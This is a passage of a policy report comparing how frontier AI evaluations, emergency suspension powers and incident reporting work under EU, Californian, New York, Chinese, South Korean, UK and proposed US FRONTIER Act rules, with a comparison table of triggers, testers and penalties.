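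An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and could renew a full order. This power would clearly cover unreleased models, unlike the Commission's power to restrict or recall models on the market. The bill also defines incidents more broadly than California does. It includes any loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be much more likely to count.

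States could no longer impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets. The clause would not affect general laws, rules on how people use AI or laws that protect children.

A different proposal, a draft by Senate negotiators, would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. If someone sued after an attack, a court might ask which tests a careful developer would have run, so voluntary guidance from safety institutes could become important evidence.

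### One evaluation under several laws

| | Trigger | Who sets the test | Who runs it | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Provider, under the Code's quality rules if it has signed | Provider and outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
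| **California** | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Developer | Developer | Public, in summary; a state office for internal use | $1 million per violation |
| **New York (from January 2027)** | Closely follows California | Developer | Developer | Public, in summary; state regulator for incidents | $1 million per violation |
| **China** | Public service that can shape opinion | National standard | Provider; officials may also test | Authorities that handle the filing | None in the standard; authorities can block or suspend a service under other rules |
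| **South Korea** | 10^26 operations, plus other criteria | Company, following the ministry's notice | Company | Ministry | 30 million won; fines suspended at first |
| **United Kingdom** | Voluntary agreement | UK AISI | UK AISI | Government and developer; some results are public | None |
| **US FRONTIER Act (bill)** | More than 10^26 operations; licensed evaluators only for very large developers | Evaluator, with government approval | Licensed evaluator | Commerce Department; public sees a redacted audit report | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

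If a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and tests the model's hacking abilities thoroughly enough for the EU's Code, the developer could summarise the same results for California and, from January, for New York. The tests would probably also support its risk assessment in South Korea. OpenAI already uses a single published framework for California and the EU.

Tests designed for California wouldn't work as well for the EU. A test that satisfies the requirements for a Californian summary might involve no outside evaluator and little elicitation, and the summary would lack the detailed results and random samples that a Model Report needs. A company that sells in several places therefore saves effort by designing its tests for the EU first.

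The FRONTIER Act would complicate this, because a very large developer could not rely on its own tests alone. One outside organisation might be able to work under both systems if it had an American licence and met the Code's definition of independence. The EU requires outside evaluators to test the model, but the Act would also require them to judge the company's framework, governance and monitoring.

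The company would have to run China's tests separately, because a hacking test with the safeguards switched off doesn't measure whether 90 percent of a chatbot's answers are free of the 31 listed risks. The company might reuse some of the Chinese questions about discrimination when it searches for other risks under the EU's Code, but it would need to check that the questions make sense in European languages and cultures.

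Incident reports are the hardest to combine. The company could keep one record of what happened, but it would have to compare that record with each law's definition of an incident and meet deadlines that range from 24 hours to 15 days. California partly solves this by letting its Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows those rules also complies with SB 53's reporting duty. The state can designate only American federal rules, so a report to the AI Office would not count, even if it contained everything California requires.
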